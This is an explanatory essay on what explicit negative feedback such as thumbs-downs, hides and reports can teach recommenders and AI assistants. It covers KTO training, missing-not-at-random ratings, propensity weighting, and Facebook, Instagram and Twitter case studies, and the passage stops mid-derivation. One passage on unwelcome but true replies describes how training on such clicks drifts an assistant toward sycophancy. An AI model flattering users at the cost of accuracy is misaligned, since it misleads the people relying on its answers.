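# What explicit negative feedback from users can and cannot teach an AI system

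## What a thumbs-down tells a learning system

Users give explicit negative feedback when they deliberately tell a computer system that an item or reply was unwanted. The best-known form is a thumbs-down, but users can also press "not interested" or "hide", dismiss a suggestion, report a post or type a complaint. Most of this feedback goes to recommenders, which choose and order items such as posts, videos or goods for each user, and to assistants built on large language models, which write replies to what users type. *CONREC* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese retail group Alibaba, lists Taobao, YouTube and TikTok among the platforms that have added a dislike button.

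Companies want thumbs-down clicks because they come from users at the moment the system disappoints them. What a system can learn from these clicks depends on how rare they are, who sends them, what the sender meant, and whether users object to what harms them or only to what displeases them.

### Buttons, behaviour and paid raters

Implicit feedback is behaviour, such as finishing a video, skipping it or leaving the app, from which a system infers a preference the user did not mean to state. It is plentiful and takes no effort from the user, but it is easy to misread. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) describes chatbots built around several such signals. The version designed to get the user to write back produced controversial messages most often, possibly because people tend to reply to provocation. A version designed to elicit long and joyful user messages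 was controversial in 8.5 per cent of its messages, compared with 17 per cent for the baseline.

Some people now produce the behaviour on purpose. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and found them swiping quickly past posts in the hope that the algorithm would take the hint. The researchers call this intentional implicit feedback. Nothing obvious in a log separates such a swipe from an idle one, whereas a press on "not interested" is at least certainly a message. (Usage in the literature varies. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Sampling in Recommendation*, count only ratings as explicit and file a press on "dislike" under implicit feedback.)

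Developers of language models also pay people to compare replies. Usually a rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to score replies so that the probability of preferring reply $a$ to reply $b$ equals $\sigma(r_a - r_b)$, where $r$ is a reply's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The developer chooses the prompts, gets a judgement on every one, and learns which reply was better as well as which was worse. A thumbs-down has none of these properties, but it comes from the person who needed the answer, who may know things about the task that no hired rater could.

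### Where the click goes

The narrowest response to a thumbs-down is to remove only the item that received it. This carries little risk, but users usually expect more, so platforms also remove similar items. Many block the whole category. Chen and colleagues consider this too broad, because a shopper who rejects bulky shoes and wired headphones has not rejected all footwear and audio equipment. They instead use a language model to predict which items the shopper would dislike, then filter out goods that closely resemble those predictions.

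A recommender can also use the click to lower scores, for example by predicting how likely the user is to press the button on each candidate item and subtracting a multiple of that prediction from the item's score. This takes some care, because the calculation can lose the difference between a negative rating and a positive one. In *Fifty Shades of Ratings*, Frolov and Oseledets (2016) examined a standard method that scores every film for a newcomer as $VV^{T}p$, where $p$ lists the newcomer's ratings and $V$ holds features learned from earlier users. If $p$ contains a single rating, changing its size scales all the scores equally, so their order stays the same. A newcomer who has rated only *Scarface* therefore gets the same list whether they gave it two stars or five. Frolov and Oseledets fixed this by treating each star value as a separate category instead of a quantity.

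A developer can train a reward model to predict which replies users will mark down, then train the assistant to write replies that the model scores well. One person's click then affects replies to everyone, including people with different needs, and the reward model applies whatever pattern it learns from the clicks to prompts that nobody rated.

A company can also use clicks to decide which version of a product to keep after an A/B test, a trial in which users randomly get one of two versions. Clicks used this way don't directly teach the model anything. Chen and colleagues report that the rate of negative feedback has become a critical measure of user satisfaction.

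Finally, a click can send a case to a person, such as a moderator who looks at a reported post or an engineer who reads a complaint. Only this route lets somebody find out what the user meant, and few cases seem to take it. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, of whom 152 had added written comments to a thumbs rating. Only 17 went on to answer a question about how satisfied they were with a follow-up.

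### Training on good and bad labels without pairs

Most methods for training language models on human judgement need pairs of replies, one preferred to the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method, raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. But a thumbs-down rates only one reply. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed in *KTO* how to train on single replies labelled good or bad. They named the method Kahneman-Tversky Optimization after the two psychologists who developed prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains.

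The method starts from a measure of how far training has shifted the model towards a given reply:

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen copy from before training. The reference point $z_0$ is the average of this quantity over the model's own replies, a measure of how far the model as a whole has drifted. (In practice Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it cheaply, by matching prompts with replies to other prompts.) The loss for one example, in the two-case form that *SLIME* (2026) gives, is:

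$$
\text{loss}(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\bigl[1-\sigma\bigl(\beta(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\bigr)\bigr] & \text{if the label is good}\\[4pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\bigl(\beta(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\bigr) & \text{if the label is bad}\end{cases}
$$

Training reduces the average loss by pushing $r_\theta$ above the reference point for good replies and below it for bad ones. The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly the effect levels off, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad labels count. The reference point $z_0$ discourages crude solutions because it also rises when the model bluntly raises a good reply's probability, so the loss barely changes.

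The weights matter because good and bad labels seldom come in equal numbers. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping the ratio $\lambda_D n_D / (\lambda_U n_U)$ between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ count the good and bad examples and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are their weights. With three thumbs-up for every thumbs-down, and $\lambda_D$ at 1, each thumbs-down would get a weight of 2 to 3. They suggest weighting bad examples even more heavily in tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad replies matters more than producing excellent ones.

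The method matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90 per cent of the good examples. But the labels came from academic collections of paired comparisons, not from people using a product. The researchers split each pair and labelled the preferred reply good and the other bad, an assumption they describe as naive. Even when they kept only one reply per prompt, they chose which one. The results therefore show that a model can learn from unpaired labels, but not what it learns when users decide which replies to label.

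When $r_\theta - z_0$ is very large in either direction, the logistic curve in the loss is nearly flat, so the example has almost no effect on training. Suppose a model strongly favours a reply and one user marks it down. The method nearly ignores that click, which helps if it was a slip but wastes an especially valuable label if the user was the only person to spot a mistake. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They also prove that when people disagree about two replies to the same prompt, the method with equal weights shifts the model towards the majority's choice, and they warn that the people behind such data may not represent the wider population.

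A "bad" label also doesn't show what a good reply would have been. The loss for a thumbs-down contains only the rejected reply. Training lowers that reply's probability, and because probabilities must add up to one, the difference goes to other replies, whether or not they are correct. Suppose a model answers that the Berlin Wall fell in 1987 and a user marks this down. The probability removed from 1987 can go to 1988 or 1991 as well as to 1989, the correct year. Roughly, the largest share goes to whichever answer was already next most likely. Only "good" labels or a written correction can show which year is right.

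Recommenders have the same difficulty. Frolov and Oseledets note that it makes little sense to offer someone who disliked *Scarface* the films least like it, since most of those films have no connection with that person's tastes. Chen and colleagues add that the range between liking and disliking is mostly indifference, so inverting a model of what people like does not produce a model of what they dislike.

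### How few replies get a rating

*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports how often users rated a coding assistant called Cider Chat. Over nine weeks, 372 users held about 6,300 conversations with it, totalling about 36,000 turns. They pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 turns (0.6 per cent), in about 2 per cent of conversations. Thumbs-downs alone must have been rarer, since that count includes thumbs-ups.

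Self-reports suggest that people give more feedback than logs show. In the ChatGPT survey, 400 of the 526 respondents said they had used the thumbs buttons, and 115 of those 400 said they did so most times or every time they used ChatGPT. Logs are a better guide to the amount of feedback, because one visit may contain many replies and people who answer a survey about feedback are probably more inclined to give it.

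Complaints are a minority of the ratings users give. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed thumbs data from Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and found that 75.7 per cent of ratings in October 2024 and 73.4 per cent in November were positive. The paper cautions that people who rate are self-selected and that their conversations may differ from ordinary use. On Taobao, the record of what a shopper clicked on, saved or bought is generally at least five times as long as the record of what they rejected. When Chen and colleagues gave both records to an existing recommendation model and asked it to predict dislikes, its hit rate was 45 per cent lower than with the rejections alone, because the longer record outweighed the rejections.

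Scarcity alone can be overcome with volume. At the Cider Chat rate, a service with a hundred million replies a day would collect hundreds of thousands of ratings a day, which would be ample if they were a random sample of all replies.

### Songs people chose to rate, and songs picked at random

The ratings people choose to give are not a random sample of their opinions. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) studied 5,400 listeners to LaunchCast, a Yahoo! internet radio service that let people rate songs from one to five and used the ratings to choose later songs. In August and September 2006, the researchers compared the ratings listeners had given of their own accord with each listener's ratings of ten songs drawn at random from a pool of 1,000. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs. When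 a listener had rated the same song in both sets, the two ratings agreed well, so the listeners had not simply become stricter.

Statisticians call such data missing not at random, because whether a rating exists depends on what the rating would have been. Marlin and colleagues used the two sets to estimate that listeners rated 1.4 per cent of the songs they would give one star and 22.5 per cent of those they would give five. Yet 78 per cent of listeners said that they "very often" rated songs they hated, against 37 per cent for songs that left them neutral. One-star ratings were probably rare because LaunchCast played people what they already liked, so songs they hated seldom came on. *Recommender Systems* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2011), another account of the same study, attributes the lower figure for neutral songs to the design of the service. Rating was the listener's only control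 over the music, so listeners had no need to rate songs they did not mind.

Two selection effects shape this feedback. The system determines which items people see, and people then choose which of those items to rate. In a chat, the user sees every reply, so the second effect matters more.

Ignoring the gap distorts both training and testing. Marlin and colleagues give an extreme example in which people leave only five-star ratings. A model trained on those ratings will learn to predict five stars for everything, and a test on more such ratings will show no errors, even if every unrated song deserves one star. On the real data, a model that allowed for the missing ratings had an average error of 0.71 stars on the random songs, compared with 1.21 for a model that did not. Reaching 0.71 required ratings of some randomly chosen songs to estimate the gap. The improvement was smaller when the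 model had to infer the pattern of missing ratings mostly from the volunteered ones.

### Weighting the ratings that exist

The standard correction is inverse propensity weighting. The propensity $P_{u,i}$ is the probability that user $u$ leaves a rating for item $i$. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, borrowed the idea from medical statistics and estimated a recommender's average error over all $U$ users and $I$ items as:

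$$\hat R=\frac{1}{U\cdot I}\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{rated}}\frac{\delta_{u,i}}{P_{u,i}}$$

where $\delta_{u,i}$ is the error on one rating. By the LaunchCast estimates, a one-star rating would count about 71 times (1 divided by 0.014) and a five-star rating about 4.4 times. The correction is right on average because a pair that appears with probability $P$ and then counts $1/P$ times contributes, in expectation, exactly once. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) uses the same weights, and the same short proof, for training a recommender. On the Yahoo! data Schnabel and colleagues cut the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99.

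Large weights make the estimate unstable. If a typical reply has a 0.6 per cent chance of being rated, each rating stands for about 170 replies, even if the user gave it by accident. Schnabel and colleagues note that deliberately overstating the smallest propensities can help, because it makes the estimate more stable, though it also adds some bias. *Reconsidering Learning Objectives in Unbiased Recommendation with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) raises the more basic objection that the true propensities are often impossible to know outside a controlled experiment.

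Even knowing every propensity exactly would not correct for people who never rate. The proof requires every propensity to be above zero, and someone who never rates adds no term to the sum, so there is nothing to reweight. The usual calculations can hide this problem. In the Yahoo! experiment, Schnabel and colleagues estimated propensities from the star value alone, pooled over all users, so the people who rate in effect stand in for those who don't. That is harmless if the two groups have the same opinions, but we cannot check that from the ratings. The LaunchCast study cannot settle the question either, because its main analysis covered only listeners who had volunteered at least ten ratings.

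### An invented example

Errors that users don't notice also go unreported. In a made-up example, an assistant gives 100,000 replies, of which 10 per cent are wrong. Users notice half of the errors and press thumbs-down on 4 per cent of those they notice. They also press it on 0.5 per cent of correct replies, out of impatience, disagreement or dislike of the tone.

| Invented case | Replies | Chance of a thumbs-down | Thumbs-downs |
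|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the user notices | 5,000 | 4% | 200 |
| Wrong, and the user does not notice | 5,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Correct | 90,000 | 0.5% | 450 |

Of the 650 thumbs-downs, 200 mark an error, or about 31 per cent. A user who notices an error is eight times as likely to click as a user with a correct reply, but most clicks still come from correct replies because they are so much more common. A reply picked at random has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and one with a thumbs-down has about three times that chance. This is a good reason to check the reply, but not enough to conclude that it was false.

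Users can't mark the other 5,000 errors because they don't notice them. Even if an engineer could separate the 200 justified clicks from the rest and give each a weight of 25, the inverse of 4 per cent, the estimate would be 5,000 errors, half the true number. Worse, suppose a new version of the assistant makes as many mistakes but words them more plausibly, so that users notice a quarter of them instead of half. Thumbs-downs would fall from 650 to 550, and an A/B test that judged the two versions by this count would show a 15 per cent improvement.

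### Four things a click may mean

The 450 clicks on correct replies still carry some information, since most of those users were presumably displeased with something. Li and colleagues found that people use explicit feedback mainly to remove inappropriate content and to make a feed more relevant. They also describe a user who presses "not interested" because her feed has grown repetitive, not because she objects to that particular post. Of the 152 ChatGPT users who had added written comments, 94 said one reason was to give feedback specific to their own use of the tool, and 32 said they wanted to raise social or ethical concerns. The button records all of these the same way. At least four meanings are worth distinguishing, because each calls for a different response.

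A thumbs-down may mean that the reply is wrong, for example because it gives a false date or code that does not run. Such an error is wrong for every user, so once somebody has confirmed it, the developer should correct the model for everyone.

A thumbs-down may instead mean that a sound response doesn't suit this user. For example, a cook who has no oven might mark down a good bread recipe. The system should record that this cook has no oven. Training a shared reward model on the click would make the system suggest bread recipes slightly less often to people who have ovens.

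Users may also press thumbs-down on a reply that is true but unwelcome. Suppose an assistant points out that a business plan loses money on every sale, and the plan's owner presses thumbs-down. The click may be a reason to make the point more tactfully, but not to leave it out. A model trained on many such clicks as though they marked errors will drift towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with and flattering users even when this makes its replies less accurate. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 because it was sycophantic.

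A thumbs-down may also report harm, such as a dangerous dose, abuse, or harmful encouragement to someone in crisis. One such report can deserve a person's attention the same day, even if few others resemble it, and averaging it with complaints about tone would hide it. A lack of negative feedback is also least reassuring when the concern is harm. For example, a man who gets help tracking a former partner's movements has no reason to press thumbs-down, and the former partner never sees the reply.

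## Facebook and Instagram: hidden posts that were not disliked, and harms that were not reported

Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, has had two opposite problems with negative feedback. On Facebook, some users pressed "hide" on posts they had enjoyed. On Instagram, many young teenagers received unwanted sexual advances, and very few people who had bad experiences there reported them.

### Hiding a post to mark it as read

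Facebook's News Feed ranks the past week's posts from a user's friends, groups and pages. The average user had more than 1,500 of these posts, according to *Who Controls Your Facebook Feed* (Oremus, 2016), an article in the online magazine Slate. A user can hide an unwanted post, and Facebook normally treated this as a request for fewer similar posts.

Facebook's data scientists knew that about 5 per cent of users did 85 per cent of the hiding, so the average person in that group hid posts roughly 100 times as often as the average person outside it. Oremus reported that when the data scientists looked closer, they found that some of these people hid almost every post they saw, including posts they had liked and commented on. These people were using the button to mark posts as read, much as other people archive their email. Only some of the heavy hiders did this, so at most 85 per cent of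 hides came from this habit.

Facebook's ranking drew on everyone's clicks and did not model each person's behaviour separately, so the archivers' hides distorted the data it used to rank posts for everyone. In 2015 Facebook began to treat hides from people who hid very large numbers of posts as a weaker sign of dislike.

Some arithmetic shows why this was sensible. How far a hide should raise the estimated chance that a user disliked a post depends on the ratio

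$$L=\frac{P(\text{hide}\mid\text{disliked})}{P(\text{hide}\mid\text{not disliked})}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that an ordinary user hides 2 per cent of the posts she dislikes and 0.01 per cent of the others. She is 200 times as likely to hide a post if she dislikes it, so a hide from her is strong evidence of dislike. A man who hides posts to archive his feed might hide 98 per cent of those he dislikes and 95 per cent of the rest. That ratio is only about 1.03, so his hides are almost no evidence of his tastes.

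Facebook cannot observe these probabilities, because it does not know which posts people dislike. It can observe how often each person hides posts, and per-user normalisation relies on that. In its simplest form, the system divides each hide by the user's own rate of hiding. A click then counts for little if it comes from somebody who hides nearly everything, and for a lot if it comes from somebody who hides one post in a thousand. (Facebook's change was cruder, since it singled out one group and left everyone else's clicks as they were.)

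Normalisation works here because archiving is a stable habit that raises a person's rate of hiding posts. But a woman whose feed fills with abuse may also hide most of what she sees, and dividing by her rate would discount her complaints because she has so many of them. Her rate alone doesn't show whether she is an archiver. A better clue is that the archivers had liked some of the posts they hid.

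Normalisation also can't separate one person's different reasons for hiding posts. If someone hides ten posts a year, five because they are offensive and five because she has seen them before, all ten still count the same. BuzzFeed reported that Facebook did try asking users who hid a post follow-up questions about whether they wanted to see less of that friend or page, or to unfollow them altogether. Like inverse propensity weighting, normalisation does nothing for people who never click. It changes only how much each person's click counts, so it can't help a platform that has misunderstood what everybody's clicks mean.

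### An angry face worth five likes

Facebook ran into that last problem with its "angry" reaction. In 2016 it let users respond to a post with "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry" as well as "like". *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article based on internal documents, reported that from 2017 Facebook's ranking counted each of the new reactions as five likes. The company reasoned that posts with many reactions kept people engaged. A user who chose "angry" therefore promoted the post more than a user who liked it.

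Facebook's formula added five points to a post for each angry reaction, whether or not the reader was objecting to the post. One reader might react angrily to a report about a corrupt mayor because she was angry with the mayor but glad to see the report. Another might do so because the post was an obvious lie that he would rather not have seen.

Some staff expected problems, and one warned that the change could produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content" and let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. Facebook's data scientists confirmed much of this in 2019, when they found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic material and low-quality news.

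Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook cut the weight of all the new reactions to four likes in 2018, and cut the angry reaction's weight to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, and an internal document recorded no change in how active they were. If that is right, giving weight to angry reactions had made the feed worse without making users more active.

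Critics thought the Washington Post made too much of the story. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the headline suggested Facebook was deliberately promoting anger, when the extra weight applied to all five new reactions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, added that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" had far more influence on the feed. It also defended the original weighting, arguing that a reaction people seldom choose is a stronger sign of interest than a routine like.

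These are good answers to the charge that Facebook set out to reward anger, but they are a weaker defense of the formula. A feed ranks individual posts, and some posts draw much more anger than others. Under the 2017 weights, a post with 60 angry reactions and no likes would earn 300 points, more than a post with 200 likes, no matter how many love reactions other posts received. The Cato Institute is probably right that the rarer click shows stronger feeling, but strong feeling can be a reason to rank a post lower as well as higher.

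Setting the weight to zero was a cautious correction, because Facebook stopped drawing any conclusion from a click it could not interpret. A negative weight would have pushed down both the lie and the report about the mayor.

### What Instagram's users said when asked

Facebook could correct both mistakes because its records included the clicks and other evidence of what users did. Harm that nobody reports is harder to find, and the main evidence about it on Instagram comes from a survey.

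Arturo Béjar ran Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015. He returned as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team from 2019 to 2021, after his teenage daughter and her friends had repeatedly received sexual advances on the app. While he was there, Instagram's researchers surveyed users about bad experiences in a project called BEEF, named after the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, the source of its questions. Their slides became a court exhibit in January 2024, and the Molly Rose Foundation (2024), a British suicide-prevention charity, gave a copy to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator.

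In June and July 2021, the researchers surveyed a random sample of users, about 238,000 people according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. They asked each person about five issues, chosen at random from a list of 22. One question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" People could answer yes, during the last seven days; yes, but longer ago; or no. Those who had experienced an issue also answered questions about one such experience, including where on Instagram it happened and what they did about it.

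The first results indicated that 24.4 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted advances in the previous week. The research team later revised this to 13 per cent, Béjar (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*. Of the advances reported by users of all ages, 68.6 per cent came through private messages and 93.8 per cent came from people the recipient did not know.

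On 5 October 2021 Béjar emailed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and other senior managers about the gap between these experiences and the reports the company received. He wrote that 51 per cent of users had a negative experience in a given week, 1 per cent of those people reported the content, and 2 per cent of those who reported it got it taken down. At those rates, out of 10,000 users, 5,100 would have a bad experience, 51 would report it and about one would see the content removed.

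The 1 per cent figure doesn't mean that 99 per cent of harassed teenagers didn't report it, because the survey's list of bad experiences was broad. It included seeing too many advertisements, having the app crash and feeling that too few people saw one's posts, and nobody would report another user for these things. The share of people who had any of the 22 problems was probably higher than 51 per cent, since each person answered questions about only five.

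Users' behaviour would not have revealed unwanted advances very clearly either. Across the whole survey, people most often responded to a bad experience by blocking or muting the account, and next most often by closing Instagram. Unwanted advances were one of the two issues least likely to discourage people from posting, so a recommender that relied on drops in posting to detect harm would have missed many of the people affected.

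### Two ways of counting harm

In public, Meta relied mainly on a different measure called prevalence, which is the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. Béjar told the Senate that the company used this measure to play down what users went through. Prevalence can be low even when harm is common. Suppose that one view in 2,000 is of a rule-breaking post and that the average user sees 2,000 posts a week. Prevalence is then only 0.05 per cent, but users see an average of one such post a week. Prevalence also leaves out messages and comments that upset people without breaking a rule.

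Meta disputes Béjar's account. In *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (Wall Street Journal, 2023), Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that the survey covered users worldwide and did not precisely define an unwanted advance. He also called it absurd to suggest that Meta saw a conflict between surveys and prevalence metrics, and said the company acts on both.

The argument resumed when a court released part of a deposition by Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. The same survey had found that nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images. Reuters' *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude* (2026) quotes Mosseri calling self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic". In a report carried by Shepparton News, Stone pointed out that the figure came from what users said, not from a review of the posts.

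Some of this criticism is fair. People misremember when things happened, and a 14-year-old may count a clumsy compliment as an advance or decide that a crude message doesn't qualify. The researchers asked for age last, so they knew it only for the 67.5 per cent of respondents who finished, and teenagers who didn't finish may have had different experiences. The revision from 24.4 to 13 per cent shows how much the result depended on how the team processed the answers. Other figures changed too. Béjar's email put bullying at 21.8 per cent of users aged 13 to 15, whereas the slides have 14.4 per cent of boys and 8.6 per cent of girls.

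Even so, the errors would have to be enormous to close the gap with the reports. If half of the teenagers behind the 13 per cent were mistaken, one in 15 teenagers would still have received an unwanted advance within a week. Stone's point about reviewing posts also works poorly for advances, because most arrived in private messages and a reviewer has to guess whether an advance was unwanted, which the recipient already knows.

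The researchers also chose whom to survey, which avoids the selection effect in volunteered complaints, though not the one that arises when people abandon a survey. They compared ordinary users with a holdout group, from whom Instagram had withheld that half-year's well-being changes. People who had the changes were less likely to say they had seen violent or disturbing images that bothered them. The number of reports could have risen or fallen after the same changes, because a better reporting tool attracts more reports.

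Courts have since heard parts of this dispute. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The penalty was $375 million, and Meta said it would appeal. In August, Béjar testified for four states in a federal trial in Oakland, California. He told jurors that young people suffered harm at high rates without getting the support they needed, according to Mekelburg and Poritz (2026), in *Ex-Meta Staffer Testifies Daughter, 14, Was Prey on Instagram*. Meta denied wrongdoing and said it had kept improving its tools to protect children. Mosseri said in defence that such problems have no "silver bullets" and that the company has to do many things that add up, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

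### Why people do not report

Sometimes the reporting form has no option for the harm a user experienced. Béjar told the Senate in 2023 that he and the teenagers he knew could find no way for a minor to flag a conversation as containing unwanted sexual advances. Reporting menus follow the company's rules, so people whose experience doesn't match a rule have to misdescribe it or give up. Béjar proposed a button for unwanted contact, with reasons in teenagers' own terms, such as "it's gross".

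People may also have learned that reporting achieves little. During Béjar's first period at Facebook, well over 90 per cent of the problems people reported did not technically break the company's rules. In half of the experiences teenagers rated as their most intense bad ones, the content looked harmless to outsiders. A photograph of a party can hurt the one friend who was not invited, but a moderator who sees only the photograph will leave it up. Fortune (2023) quotes Béjar's email about an upsetting comment that he acknowledged came nowhere near breaking a rule. He did not think more reporting or more content review would solve the problem.

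Blocking is quicker than reporting and often works for the user, but the company learns much less from it. Béjar gave the example of one person who blocks an annoying friend for a day and another who blocks a predator. Instagram records both as blocks, and unless it asks for a reason, it cannot tell which account is a danger to other people. The blocked sender can still contact somebody else.

Other people stay quiet because they are embarrassed. Thorn, an American organisation that works against child sexual abuse, found in its 2025 research that fear and shame still stop young people from telling anyone about online sexual interactions, and that preteens had become less likely to tell anyone than in earlier years. The Instagram survey is consistent with this, although it covers all ages and many milder problems. Talking to a parent or close friend was the second least common response to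 a bad experience. If people feel more shame about more serious experiences, the worst ones could be among the least reported.

The effort required also affects whether users give feedback, though perhaps less than one might expect. At the Oakland trial, Béjar criticised "Take a Break", an Instagram feature that reminds people to stop scrolling, because users had to switch it on themselves. *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that, in Béjar's experience, very few people turn on such settings. Yet teenagers were willing to answer quite long series of questions when they expected help at the end.

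Béjar's evidence for this comes from his first period at Facebook, when his team built a tool that asked teenagers what was happening, what they felt and how strongly, in words the team had tested with teenagers. The tool then offered help based on their answers. At first, 11 per cent of 13- and 14-year-olds completed the questions. After the team reworked the tool, 82 per cent did, even though it had more steps and covered more kinds of problem. This was not a controlled trial, and the completion rate presumably excludes teenagers who never opened the tool. But such a large rise suggests that much of the earlier non-response was due to the form's design.

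The redesign also reduced the number of reports that moderators had to review. Once teenagers could say that somebody was just being annoying, they no longer had to present the behavior as a breach of the rules. Moderators then had more time for cases where they could help. But reports would also have fallen if teenagers had given up on reporting, so the drop does not by itself show that Facebook became safer.

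Meta and a coalition of attorneys general settled the Oakland case on 26 August 2026, and the judge approved the agreement, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. Meta must give teenagers a better way to report potentially harmful content and respond to 90 per cent of those reports within six hours, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Faster replies may persuade more teenagers that reporting is worth the trouble. But the target covers only people who report, who made up about 1 per cent of those with a bad experience in Béjar's 2021 figures, so Meta could meet it while most harm went unreported. Béjar had asked the Senate to require regular surveys of teenagers with published results, which would show whether that was happening. The attorney general's summary of the main terms includes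 an independent auditor but does not mention such a survey.

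## Twitter and X: a rare button used to calibrate the common signals

Facebook gave the angry reaction five points without knowing what people meant by it. Researchers at Twitter, now X, tried to use data to estimate what such actions mean. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) started with "See less often", a rarely used button whose meaning they thought they understood. They used it to estimate how strongly likes, replies and other common actions indicate that a user valued a post.

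### Value as a hidden variable

The study covered notifications that Twitter's algorithm chose to send, such as a message that several friends had liked a tweet. In the model, each notification either has value for its recipient ($V=1$) or does not ($V=0$). Nobody observes $V$ directly, and Twitter's logs contain only behaviour, such as clicking, liking, replying or lingering on the tweet for more than six seconds. People presumably do these things more often when they value a notification, but they also reply in anger and click to find out what a tweet is about.

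Behaviour alone can't fix the meaning of the hidden variable, because nothing in the logs shows which notifications are the valued ones. Milli and colleagues therefore added an anchor, a behaviour $A$ whose relation to value the designer specifies in advance. Their anchor was a press on "See less often", and they assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value:

$$P(V=1\mid A=1)=0$$

The method also depends on three conditions. People must press the button at different rates on valued and unvalued notifications, whatever else they did. The press must not cause any of the other behaviours, which is plausible if pressing the button is the last thing a user does. And a press must mean the same thing whether or not the user opened the tweet first.

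### From one button to all the others

In the simplest version of the model, the press depends only on value. Let $s$ be the share of unvalued notifications on which people press the button. Every press falls on an unvalued notification, so for any other behaviour $X$, such as a like:

$$P(V=0\mid X=1)=\frac{P(A=1\mid X=1)}{s}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Twitter sends a million notifications, users do not value half of them, and they press the button 1,000 times. Each press represents 500 notifications that users did not value. If users liked the tweets in 100,000 notifications and pressed the button on ten of those, they did not value about 5,000 of the tweets they liked, so a like indicates value 95 per cent of the time. If they followed a link in another 100,000 and pressed the button on 40 of those, following a link indicates value 80 per cent of the time. This is the same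 reasoning as inverse propensity weighting, with the button used in place of a rating.

The researchers assumed that people value half of notifications and did not measure the actual share. They say the choice matters little because it only rescales the results. The 95 per cent in the example is therefore useful for comparing a like with a link click, but not for estimating how many likes are sincere.

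The simplest version failed on the real data. It gave negative probabilities of value after most behaviours, which the researchers rounded up to zero. In the example, users press the button on 0.2 per cent of unvalued notifications. If people who click through to the tweet press it 0.3 per cent of the time, the formula gives a 150 per cent probability that their notifications are unvalued, and so a probability of value of minus 50 per cent.

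People were in fact more likely to press "See less often" after they had clicked or opened the notification, probably because they needed to see the tweet before judging it. A second model included which actions require others, such as opening a tweet before replying, but left out this link between clicking or opening and pressing the button. Under that model, most behaviours still counted as evidence against value. In the full model, the press depended on clicking and opening as well as on value, which amounts to estimating a separate $s$ for each route to the tweet.

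That requires knowing how often people click on notifications they don't value. Milli and colleagues estimated this from notifications that Twitter had sent at random, assuming that none of them had any value. They compared these with notifications the algorithm had chosen, assuming that half of those were valuable. They call this a rough heuristic. If the algorithm had learned to attract clicks, people would click on its choices more often than on the random ones without valuing them more.

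### What the signals turned out to mean

The researchers fitted the model to three days of data from millions of users. A click raised the probability of value from the assumed 50 per cent to 65 per cent, watching a video to 77 per cent, following a link to 84 per cent and a reply to 93 per cent. Combinations of signals also mattered. A long session in the app raised the probability to 91 per cent when it followed opening the notification from the phone's home screen, but only to 64 per cent when it followed a click inside the app, since somebody already using the app might have stayed anyway.

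These results are plausible, but Milli and colleagues tested the estimates by checking whether they matched expectations, and added the dependence on clicking and opening after an earlier version failed that check. They argue, fairly, that engagement figures can't validate a measure meant to differ from engagement. They recommend comparing the estimates with surveys of what users value and watching whether more people complain or leave, but they report neither. Such a comparison matters most for the high reply estimate, because an angry reply counts as a sign of value unless people who reply angrily also tend to press the button.

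### When the button misleads

The label "See less often" asks for fewer notifications, and a user can want fewer of something they value. If a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of presses falls on valued notifications, for no reason connected with other behaviour, the damage is mild. When the true probability of value after some behaviour is $v$, the simple model will estimate

$$\hat v=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,v$$

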